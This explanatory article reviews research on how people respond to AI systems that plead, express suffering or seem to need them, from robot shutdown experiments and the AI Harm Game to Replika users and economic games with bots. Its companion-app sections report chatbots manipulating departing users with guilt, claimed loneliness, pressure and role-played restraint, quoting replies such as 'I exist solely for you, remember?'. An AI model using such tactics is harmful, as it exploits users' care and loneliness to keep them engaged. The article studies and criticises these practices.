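*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) examined a shutdown in which the robot did not ask to stay on. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were interested. A researcher then asked them to turn the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, and 17 of these 20 described the result with words such as "lifeless" or "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and 17 of 20 used neutral terms such as going to sleep. One person thought the folding arm had broken down.

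The arm had no face and nobody had presented it as a companion, so people can talk about a machine's death even when it has no companion role and doesn't simulate a need. But Oberlender and Erel collected these descriptions after the shutdown and did not report how long people took to press the switch, so a student who thought the arm looked as if it were dying may not have been reluctant to turn it off.

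A robot's plea is also a designer's choice. In earlier experiments, reported in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz found that a robot's protests and signs of distress could lead people to behave more ethically. They were looking for ways to encourage such behaviour when robots and their operators come into conflict.

Nobody appears to have published a switch-off experiment with a robot that runs on a large language model. Such a robot could reply to an apology and adapt its plea to the person without a hidden experimenter. The closest recent counterpart is an online experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which participants said goodbye to a chatbot instead of switching off a robot. They chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, learned that their required time was over, and chose a farewell message. The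 chatbot could then respond with an appeal to stay. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), people stayed longer and exchanged more messages after every type of appeal than in the control conditions. Some reported guilt, while others felt angry or "creeped out".

These participants were free to leave, so they did not have to choose between the chatbot's appeal and a human's order. But the extra time they stayed is as hard to interpret as the delay before switching off a robot, because people may stay to argue with a chatbot or to see what it will say next.

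## A game in which hurting a chatbot pays

People who heard a robot ask to stay on lost almost nothing by leaving it on, and a human experimenter had usually told them to switch it off. The psychologists Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola changed both conditions in an online experiment called the AI Harm Game, where participants earn less money if they spare the AI and nobody tells them what to do. The game also counts choices, which are easier to interpret than a delay in seconds.

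### How the game works

In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola explained the procedure. Participants first chat with a modified version of ChatGPT, so that they know they are dealing with a working AI. Throughout the study, the chatbot claims to be conscious and able to suffer. Participants rate how capable of suffering they think it is and then learn the rules of the game.

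In each of three rounds, participants press one of two buttons, to harm the AI or not to harm it. The instructions tell them that harm will make the AI simulate suffering and receive negative feedback, and that, according to experts, nobody can rule out that it really suffers. If they choose harm, they earn an extra five cents and the AI responds with something like "Oh, this really hurts, please stop, don't torture me." Otherwise they earn nothing extra and the AI thanks them. After the third round, participants rate the AI's capacity to suffer again.

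Someone who harms the AI every time therefore earns an extra 15 cents. Sparing it costs the participant money but gives the AI none, unlike in experiments where people share money with a machine. The researchers also instructed the model not to experience true suffering, in case the study accidentally harmed an AI, and did not tell participants about this instruction.

Allen and Caviola considered naming the game after Milgram, whose participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. They decided against it because Milgram's experimenter pressed people to continue, while in their game the only pressure is the money.

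### Two versions, two rates

The researchers have reported two versions of the game. *Reluctance to Harm AI* describes the earlier one, in which 394 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, played with ChatGPT-4. On average, they harmed it in 1.8 of the 3 rounds. *Moral Concern for AI* describes the later one, in which 498 people in the United States played with a newer model, GPT-4o, and harmed it in an average of 1.4 rounds. Harming the chatbot paid five cents a round, so the average participant in the later version gave up 8 of the 15 cents on offer.

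The difference between the versions is probably not due to chance. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.2 rounds, even if people's choices varied as widely as possible. But the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the groups themselves may have been different, and the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o pleaded more effectively.

An average of 1.4 could mean that nearly half the participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or that most people harmed it in some rounds and spared it in others. Either way, at least half gave up money to spare the AI at least once, because participants spared it in 1.6 rounds on average and nobody could spare it more than three times. By the same reasoning, the minimum for the earlier version is about four in ten.

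Most participants did this for something they thought could not suffer. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports that in the earlier version, participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer at an average of 9.5 before the game and 15.1 after it, on a scale where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's. They tended to regard the display as pretence, which is unsurprising because the instructions had called the suffering simulated. In the interview about the later version, Caviola said that most people gave ratings of zero or very close to zero both before and after the game.

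Some of the people who gave up money to spare the AI probably doubted that it could suffer. The figures alone don't prove this, because the sceptics could have harmed the AI in every round while a minority who believed it could suffer spared it. However, according to Caviola, participants usually said that they didn't think the AI could really suffer but still thought it was wrong to harm it.

Participants in the later version became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. The first plea may have affected them, or some may have pressed the button once out of curiosity and not wanted to see the result again. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it. People who scored higher on selfishness or on psychopathy, a trait that involves little empathy or remorse, were more willing. The link with psychopathy suggests that some of the dispositions that affect how people treat each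 other also affect this choice. Selfishness is weaker evidence of this, because a selfish person may just want the five cents more.

### Why give up the money?

Moral caution is one possible reason. A participant may think the AI is very unlikely to suffer but still not want to take the risk for five cents. If someone would pay five dollars to spare an AI they were sure would suffer, then sparing one they think has a 1% chance of suffering is worth five cents to them.

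Caviola argues that people's ratings of AI sentience, the capacity to feel, are too low to carry much moral weight. For example, when Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people how capable ChatGPT was of experience, the median answer was 16 out of 100. But a little moral weight is enough to outweigh a five-cent bonus. In a repeat of the game with a larger bonus, people were more willing to harm the AI. This would happen if people were being cautious in case the AI could feel, but also if they were protecting their self-image or avoiding an unpleasant message and would give that up for enough money.

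Calum Chace, one of the interviewers, suggested that facing the choice might have changed people's minds about whether the AI was conscious. The ratings did rise in the earlier version, but by less than six points, which is too little to explain most of the reluctance in the Harm Game. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports a similar effect, with participants thinking a robot more capable of feeling pain if someone had deliberately harmed it.

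The researchers tested the simplest explanation for why people spared the AI, which is that they dislike reading pleas for mercy. In another condition, they told participants that the AI's replies had been written before the study began, but kept the buttons, the payments and the kind of text the same. Caviola said in the interview that people were then "completely willing to harm", but didn't give a rate. This suggests that neither distaste for the text nor reluctance to press a button labelled "harm" was the main reason people spared the AI, since both would have applied in this condition too.

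The result is also evidence against the idea that people hesitate purely out of mindless habit. If the words of a plea automatically triggered a social response, it should not have mattered when they were written, but people's beliefs about the exchange made the difference. More people felt they had interacted with "someone" when they thought the AI was responding live. Caviola concludes that people hesitate only if they feel that someone is there, even if they don't think this someone is conscious. A habit that depends on taking part in a live exchange could still play a role.

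Caviola also takes the result as evidence that beliefs about consciousness did not hold people back, but the result does not rule out moral caution. A cautious person has no reason to spare the AI when its replies were written in advance, because pressing the button then affects nothing that could suffer. Researchers could test for caution by keeping the exchange live and changing only what they tell people about the chance of suffering. If people spared the AI just as often after being told that experts had ruled out suffering, caution could not be the reason.

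Caviola did not describe a condition in which a live AI responded without emotion, for instance by only confirming the choice, so we can't tell how much of the reluctance comes from the display of suffering and how much from the idea of harming anything that responds. People spared Horstmann's robot far more often when it objected than when it stayed silent. A chatbot's plea may well have a similar effect, but the game does not measure that effect separately.

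Concern for self-image best fits the participants' explanations. Caviola summarised a typical one as "I don't want to be the type of person who does that." On this view, pressing the button is wrong because of what it shows about the person, whether or not the AI feels anything. This would also explain why people harmed the AI freely when the replies were pre-written, since revealing them is like turning to an unpleasant page in a book, which doesn't make anyone cruel. However, people gave these reasons after choosing, and someone who spared the AI on impulse might later describe it as a matter of principle.

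The wish to look good to others is harder to separate from self-image. The participants were online and did not have to face an experimenter, but they knew that researchers would see their choices and ask about them. They also had some reason to worry about their reputation, since the experiments on deliberately harmed robots found that people judged someone who harmed a robot as less prosocial than someone who treated it kindly. The link with psychopathy does not distinguish the two motives, because people with little empathy may also care less about what others think of them. A study could test this by having a computer override some choices at random, so that researchers could not tell what any individual had chosen. If people then harmed the AI much more often, they had probably been concerned about how they looked.

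### An AI left out of a game

An experiment that involved neither money nor pleading provides better evidence for habit. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes the study, by Jianan Zhou and colleagues at Imperial College London. They had 244 people aged 18 to 62 play Cyberball, an online game in which players throw each other a virtual ball. Psychologists use it to study how people react when someone is left out. Each participant played with a human and an AI agent. In some games, the human threw the ball to the agent a fair number of times, and in others, the human threw it only to the participant.

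When the human left the agent out, participants threw it the ball more often, as people had done for excluded humans in earlier research. They also felt more sympathy for it. But they did not think less of the human who excluded it, although people usually dislike someone who excludes another person. Zhou and colleagues concluded that participants applied the norm of including everyone "mindlessly", without seeing the agent as comparable to a human.

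Throwing a virtual ball requires no sacrifice, so this is weaker evidence of concern than giving up money. Participants may also have wanted a better game, since the ball would otherwise have gone back and forth between two players. Still, the experiment shows that people may include an AI even without a request from it. Younger participants were less likely to compensate the agent, which matches the age difference in the Harm Game and the finding that adults under 30 were less polite to computers. Such responses may become rarer over time if this is a difference between generations, rather than a result of people growing more considerate with age.

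### A chatbot without a role

Participants in the Harm Game met the AI for a few minutes as a stranger, not as a companion, assistant or supervisor. The game therefore measures how people respond to a simulated need and cannot show whether they respond to a role. Participants would also create that need themselves by pressing a button. People think they should avoid hurting strangers as well as friends, and the norm of care requires more than avoiding harm.

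The researchers could test the role hypothesis by introducing the same AI, with identical replies, as a friend to some participants and as a workplace supervisor to others. The hypothesis predicts that people would spare the friend more often. A third group, told they were playing with a human, would show how closely people's treatment of the AI matches their treatment of a person. The reported versions do not include these comparisons, so we do not know how many people would hurt a human stranger for the same five cents.

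Caviola acknowledges that the interactions were brief and artificial, and suggests that a companion app such as Replika might affect people's beliefs more. Imagining a relationship had little effect on them. Ali Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a warm, friendly colleague named Emma who turned out to be an AI. Even when told that experts agreed Emma had real feelings, 70 per cent attributed more feeling to an ant. When others imagined working with Emma regularly for a year, their ratings were only slightly higher and still below the ant's. But imagining a year of conversations is very different from having them, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel in unfamiliar situations.

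### What makes harming an AI seem wrong

An online experiment published in 2024 did vary the purpose of an AI. Researchers asked 1,163 people in the United States to read descriptions of two AIs at a time and choose which it would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The descriptions drew on 11 features, including the AI's body, its intelligence, how much it expressed emotions and its purpose in society. The researchers randomized the features so they could estimate each one's effect separately.

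People were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose an AI that worked for a business than one made for social companionship. Compared with companions, they were also about 12 points less likely to choose AIs made for entertainment and about 8 points less likely to choose AIs made for scientific experiments. This is direct evidence that an AI's role affects how much moral concern people think it deserves. Other features mattered more. People were 22 points more likely to choose an AI that expressed emotions to a great extent than one that expressed none, and acting on moral judgments had a slightly larger effect, at 24 points. A human-like body added 16 points compared with no body.

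The effect of purpose may also include some of the effect of emotion. Each person saw only seven of the 11 features, so someone who read that an AI was a companion, but not whether it expressed emotions, could have assumed that it did. People also had to choose one of the two AIs, even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The experiment can therefore show that people rank companions above business AIs, but not that they would give up anything for a companion.

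*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, keeping the AI's role the same while changing what people believed about its mind. In four experiments, 2,702 people in the United States read about Corion, an artificial assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The descriptions presented Corion as sentient, as autonomous (able to set its own goals and act independently), as both or as neither. In every version, Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped for the day.

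Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy more consistently made AI seem threatening. The first conclusion is less secure than the second, because autonomy had the larger effect on moral consideration in the first two experiments, which tested the qualities separately. Sentience had the larger effect in the two later experiments, which varied both qualities together. In those experiments, people also showed Corion more moral consideration when it had either quality than when it had neither. This fits Caviola's suggestion that people in the Harm Game may have responded to something like agency or intelligence as well as to the possibility of suffering.

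The effects on moral consideration were small even when the effects on belief were large. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised the average rating of its sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100. Agreement that AIs deserve good treatment rose by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the questions were about robots and AIs in general, and people may have thought Corion deserved better treatment than most. Even so, together with the Harm Game, where people who barely believed in the AI's suffering still spared it about half the time, the result suggests that perceived mind affects but does not determine how people think they should treat an AI.

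The comparison of features and the Corion experiments both recorded opinions about imaginary AIs, and participants had nothing at stake when they answered. When the victims are human, such opinions can predict poorly how people act. *What we say and what we do* compared people who could earn real money by letting another person receive painful electric shocks with people who only imagined the choice. Those with real money at stake were more willing to cause pain.

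## Companion chatbots that say they are sad or lonely

Unlike participants in the AI Harm Game, users of companion apps have often talked with the same chatbot for months, and the company that provides it presented it from the start as a friend or partner. If an AI's role affects how people treat it, the effect should be easy to see in these users. But it is harder to separate from other influences, because the users chose the role themselves and the company earns money when they stay.

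Much of the research concerns Replika, an app that the American company Luka launched in 2017 and has advertised as "The AI companion who cares".

### How an app produces a need

A companion app gives its chatbot a name, an appearance, a personality and usually a relationship to the user. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that paying subscribers could make their Replika a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with it. A language model then writes what such a character might say. Lovers in novels and chat logs often write "I missed you", so a model playing a girlfriend can write it too, whether or not anything in the system misses anyone.

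The app stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so a chatbot that says it is lonely can make the message personal by mentioning the user's new job or last week's quarrel. The app can also send the first message of the day, so a user who hadn't planned to talk can get a message saying the chatbot is lonely.

*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) reports that users described Replikas that had elaborate histories of family trouble and illness. Some chatbots claimed to be depressed, and many told users they felt lonely when the users were away. A Replika might answer "I might be" when asked whether it was sentient.

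Part of the need a companion expresses can come from the user. Users noticed that Replika tended to mirror what they typed, so a depressed person could end up with a companion that also sounded depressed. One user felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a Replika this way. Design also matters. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as hypotheses to test, that companies may design companions so that users suspend their disbelief about the AI's emotions and desires, and that companions tend to make people feel protective.

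### What users do in return

Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts that 500 users of Replika's Reddit community wrote between 2017 and 2021. They found that users considered the relationship from the chatbot's side and felt they had to attend to its needs, which they call role-taking. One user imagined the Replika waiting by her phone and felt guilty about not talking to her enough. Another, whose Replika said it was empty inside and saw no point in living, did everything possible to "let her know she is loved". When a third told their Replika that they planned to delete it, the chatbot "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway and asked the community how to deal with the guilt.

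Others resented the demands, called their Replikas "clingy" or "toxic", and compared them to abusive partners, yet some of these users stayed. Putting up with weeks of distressing conversation to look after a chatbot takes more sacrifice than sending a single kind reply, so these posts are better evidence of care. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) also reports, as an established finding about Replika, that users provide support as well as receive it, and express "genuine care for the AI's supposed well-being".

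Concern for a companion can keep people away from the app. Knox and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post from about 2022 in which a user wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program", but worried about what would happen to their companion when the user died. The user asked how she could go on without them and feared that she would curl up in a corner of her virtual space forever. This troubled them so much that they had not spoken to her for about a day.

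*Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* (de Ruiter, 2026) describes how such obligations feel, drawing on two interviews each with six Replika users and five ChatGPT users about a companion that mattered to them. John, who works in IT, felt guilty that he tended to fall asleep before he could tell his companion about the end of his day. Chloe could have pressed a button to replace a hurtful reply, but she told her companion that she disliked its tone, as she might have told a person.

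The most direct evidence about role comes from Lisa, a student who used ChatGPT both as a friend and as a tool for summarising articles. Using it as a tool made her feel guilty. Asking for a summary felt like "an order to a robot", even when she said please, and she added, "I won't do that to my friends." The software was the same in both uses, but the order felt wrong because she also regarded ChatGPT as a friend. This is what the role hypothesis predicts, although the evidence comes from one person, and she gave the order anyway.

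### Who chooses a companion

People who choose companion apps are not a random sample of the population, and the researchers selected among them further. Laestadius and colleagues were studying mental health, so they selected posts containing words such as "depressed", "lonely" or "suicidal". Their sample can show that some users feel obliged to a chatbot, but not how many. De Ruiter recruited only people who considered their AI companion important in their lives, which excludes people who tried one and lost interest.

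People who use companion chatbots also differ from other people before they start using them. Xie and Pentina (2022) interviewed 14 Replika users and concluded that people can become attached to a chatbot when they are in distress and lack human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90 per cent were lonely, compared with 53 per cent in similar student populations. Lonely people may be more responsive to a chatbot that seems to need them, or they may have fewer people to look after, and either could lead them to show care that most people would not.

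De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users, whom they found through Reddit, to rate how close they felt in eight relationships. The users felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. But they felt about as close to their colleagues as to the brands and apps they used, so the result may reflect weak ties to people as much as a strong tie to the chatbot.

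### The Replika update of 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them in advance. Companions that had flirted the day before now responded with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

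Many users described this as something that had happened to their companion. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), they wrote on Reddit that their companions had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts. Laestadius and colleagues had already found a user accusing the developers of killing and "lobotomizing" people's friends after Luka put free features behind a subscription in late 2020. Users saw the company and the individual Replika as separate, and believed that the company could wrong the Replika.

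De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 per day before the update to 374 per day after it, and the share that a language classifier rated as negative rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. To check the classifier, two of them read 100 posts that it had labelled sad. In 65, the writer did express sadness, and in 40, the writer linked it to the complete loss of their Replika.

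Posts with language suggesting mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Their share grew fivefold but remained small. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, so some users reacted as customers. The figures don't show how many of these users also grieved.

Grief also differs from compassion. A user who feels "sexually rejected" is upset about their own loss, while one who says that the company lobotomized their companion is upset on the companion's behalf. The analysis of sadness combines the two. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn if various things ceased to exist. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite brand at 47. Users expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app or their car, so mourning seems to measure something more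 specific than disappointment, though it still concerns what the user would miss.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update to their app. When the update left the companion cold and uninterested in them, mourning averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when nothing changed. An offer to restore the old version lowered the average to 39. In another experiment, some participants imagined a technical improvement that let the companion talk to more than 8,000 people and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that this made the app more capable, but they mourned more than participants who imagined better language skills.

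In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5, and some users grieved. One person quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves" on the new model. De Freitas reports that users showed stronger signs of loss after the Replika update, and that ChatGPT users generally felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they rated. This fits the role hypothesis, since Luka sells Replika as a companion and OpenAI sells ChatGPT as an assistant, but the products, updates and users also differed in other ways. With both products, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to, which suggests that the role a user gives an AI can matter as much as the provider's description.

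### When users say goodbye

Most people close a chatbot app without saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found goodbyes in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three datasets. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half among some of the longest. Closing an app doesn't require a goodbye, so saying one is a small courtesy to the machine. It also signals that the user is about to leave.

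To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a human user on six popular apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Two researchers independently sorted the replies into six kinds of emotional manipulation or none, and they agreed almost perfectly.

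PolyBuzz companions used at least one of these tactics in 59 per cent of replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, never used them. Each conversation was new, so the results show how the apps respond to new users, and long-term users may see these tactics more or less often. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had intended such replies or the models had learned them in training.

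The 37 per cent figure greatly overstates how often these companions claimed to be sad or lonely when someone left, because only some of the tactics involve the companion expressing a need. The clearest case is "emotional neglect", in which the companion implies that the user's departure will hurt it. This appeared in 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about 8 per cent. "Premature exit", which makes people feel that they are leaving too soon, appeared in 128. The other categories were pressure to answer a question, fear of missing out, physical restraint in role play, and ignoring the farewell.

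The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults in the 15-minute chats described earlier. The companion, named Jessie, replied to each farewell with one of the messages below, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Tactic | Replies with this tactic in the audit, out of 1,000 | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
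|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | None | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | Emotional neglect | 79 | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | Premature exit | 128 | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | Pressure to respond | 74 | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | Restraint | 50 | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
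| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Fear of missing out | 58 | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Appealing to the chatbot's need was the least effective of the five tactics. It added about 26 seconds, less than a third of what promising one more thing added. The widely reported 14-fold increase in engagement is the increase in messages sent after that promise, from a base of about one message for every four people.

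Participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through a particular feeling. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each tactic, but not why they stayed longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the promise. After the plea of need, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because neediness put people off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. However, participants gave the ratings after the conversation ended, so some may have become angry only while arguing with Jessie.

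People were kinder in their messages than in their ratings. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. After the plea of need, 54 per cent responded politely and 21 per cent negatively. One participant replied to Jessie's plea, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many people were gentle in leaving a chatbot they had talked to for a quarter of an hour, but few of them decided to stay.

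In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. The researchers did not repeat this test with the plea of need, where a longer relationship ought to matter most.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 when it pleaded that it needed the user, compared with 46 when it gave a neutral reply. Their willingness to criticise it to others averaged 62, compared with 35. Neither rating was higher than after the neutral reply when the app promised one more thing. An April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they thought the app was trying to manipulate them.

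This backlash is weaker evidence against the role hypothesis than it may seem, because a human who declared after 15 minutes that they existed only for you would also drive most people away. After the first experiment, some participants discussed Jessie on Reddit, and one wrote that it "reminded me of some former 'friends'". This participant was applying the norms of friendship, which Jessie had broken.

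### Belief, make-believe, attachment and guilt

Some users care for a companion because they think it may have feelings. Laestadius and colleagues found users who sincerely asked whether Replika was sentient, and one who wondered whether it was unethical to delete something that could feel love and loneliness. But this belief cannot explain everyone's behaviour. Another user wrote of their companion that "she's not real", but also that the two of them "really" loved each other. Chloe told de Ruiter, "I know it's an algorithm, I know how it works".

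Make-believe would explain how a person can hold both views. Users role-play hikes and dinners with their companions, and someone who enjoys a shared story has good reason to comfort a sad character in it. Tim, one of de Ruiter's interviewees, seemed to be playing along when he called his companion's promise to think of him forever "very funny and sweet", though he also said that he loved her. The explanation works less well for the user who deleted a crying Replika and needed advice about guilt, because people who cry at a film rarely feel that they have wronged a character by leaving the cinema.

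A user who is attached to a companion mainly wants to keep a source of comfort. Laestadius and colleagues point out that ignoring a Replika's distress would not bring back the loving companion a user had come to rely on, but consoling it might. This looks like care, but the user is partly trying to recover their own support. Researchers could separate the two motives by having another character comfort the companion. A user who was worried about its sadness should be relieved, while one who feared losing its affection might be jealous.

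Guilt is the best evidence that users apply a norm, because people feel guilty when they think they have fallen short of what they owe. De Ruiter interprets this guilt using the philosopher Peter Strawson's distinction between two attitudes. We feel resentment, gratitude or guilt toward those we treat as participants in a relationship, and take an "objective" attitude toward those we manage or handle. The interviewees kept moving between the two. Sabrina forgave her companion's memory lapses more readily than her husband's, because she blamed the companion's on OpenAI's design. Adele once reminded her companion, "You're here to make me happy." Few interviewees mentioned gratitude, perhaps because they were paying for a service. People don't expect a human friendship to be so one-sided, so even these devoted users followed the norms of friendship only in part.

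De Freitas argues that a companion's displays of distress give users a second motive to stay, besides attachment. Attachment makes people seek comfort from the companion, while a separate caregiving system makes them want to comfort it when it seems distressed. A user who leaves then both loses a source of comfort and abandons someone in need. The farewell experiment gives this idea little support, because the plea of need had the weakest effect and guilt did not explain that effect. De Freitas predicts that such pleas will work better on people who are already attached, which would reconcile the experiment with the guilt that Replika users describe. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to weeks of personal conversation or small talk before the companion asks them to stay.

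### Profit and relief from loneliness

Most of the audited apps sold subscriptions or extras, and some also showed advertisements, which gives companies a commercial reason to make companions needy. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that such companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. De Freitas adds that people may care less for each other if they direct their concern to a chatbot, and considers adolescents especially vulnerable, as well as older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

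There is good evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier experiments that talking with one helped about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week, each session brought relief, but the effect did not build up. Longer trials are less encouraging. In a study by Li and colleagues (2026), daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to three weeks of daily chatbot conversations or word games and found no overall difference in loneliness or social health. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports on research that suggests a short-term benefit and possible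 harm later.

This benefit doesn't seem to require a companion that suffers. In the loneliness experiments, people felt better mainly because they felt heard, and a chatbot can make people feel heard by responding well to their troubles without having any of its own. The case for simulated need has to rest on something else, such as the satisfaction of being needed or practice in caring. Some users do report the satisfaction of being needed. One told the Replika community that they and their chatbot helped each other "get through the day". An older person with nobody left to look after might also value being needed, though De Freitas considers it a risk.

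There is less evidence that chatbots give people useful practice at comforting each other. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18 per cent used companions to practise social interactions. Some Replika users also thought their social skills had improved. But De Freitas's review cites no study of whether comforting a chatbot makes people better at comforting each other. A companion may be poor practice if it always accepts comfort and asks for it at inconvenient times only when this benefits its maker.

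Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets from the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset many owners. Knox and colleagues mention a gentler design in some versions, where the pet grew up, found a partner and left home. The child had met its simulated needs and could stop caring for it without having abandoned it.

### Laws on simulated distress

American states have begun to regulate these displays. Twelve states had enacted laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Legislators have focused mostly on disclosure, suicide prevention and the protection of minors. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The California Legislature's *SB 243* requires operators to tell users that a chatbot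 is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and always to tell users they know to be minors.

Two bills address chatbots that simulate emotional need. Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 5984* would require operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship. These include excessive praise, imitating a romantic partner, prompting users to return for emotional support, and simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation or use the app less. An Illinois General Assembly bill defines "simulated distress for retention" as unsolicited messages expressing such feelings when a user tries to leave, cut back or delete their account.

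Disclosure can correct a false belief that the chatbot is human, but it will do little for people like Chloe, who know they are talking to an algorithm and still feel obliged to it. The two bills can help such people because they restrict the chatbot's emotional displays, whatever the user believes. But their wording on distress is narrow. It would cover a Replika that cries when its user mentions deleting it, but not one that starts the next morning's conversation by saying it spent the night alone.

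## Sharing money with a machine partner

Researchers have also studied kindness toward machines in games for money, where a person can give the machine part of the winnings or keep everything. The machine doesn't plead or claim to be lonely. Its role is that of an exchange partner, to whom people owe a fair return but not the comfort they would owe a friend. The evidence of confusion that Reinecke and colleagues cited came from research on such games.

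### A small society with bots in it

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The main experiment took place in 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT were available. The machine players were simple programs that chose at random and appeared on screen as the word "Bot" with a picture of a robot.

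A Helper starts with some money and a Beneficiary with none. The Helper either splits the money equally or keeps it all. A Punisher sees this choice and, if the Helper kept everything, can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. Then a Trustor, who has seen what the Helper or the Punisher did, decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. Trustors were always human, but a bot could play any of the other roles.

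Suppose, using the real rules but invented stakes, that the Helper, the Punisher and the Trustor each start with 100 points. A Helper who shares has 50 points left. One who refuses keeps 100, or 50 if the Punisher spends 25 points to intervene. The Trustor then decides how much to send the Helper, knowing only how the Helper behaved earlier. If the Trustor sends 60 points, they are tripled to 180. The Trustor ends up with 130 points if the Helper returns 90, and 40 if the Helper returns nothing.

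The table compares humans and bots in each position. "Trust gained" is the proportion of their money that Trustors sent to players who had shared, or punished, minus the proportion they sent to players who had not.

| Position of the human or bot | What people did | Human | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Shared with it | 86% | 59% |
| Beneficiary | Trust gained by sharing with it | 54 points | 36 points |
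| Beneficiary | Punished a person who refused to share with it | 48% | 27% |
| Beneficiary | Trust gained by punishing that refusal | 21 points | 5 points |
| Helper | Trust it gained by sharing | 54 points | 45 points |
| Helper | Punished it for refusing to share | 48% | 42% (not significant) |
| Punisher | Trust it gained by punishing | 21 points | 19 points (not significant) |

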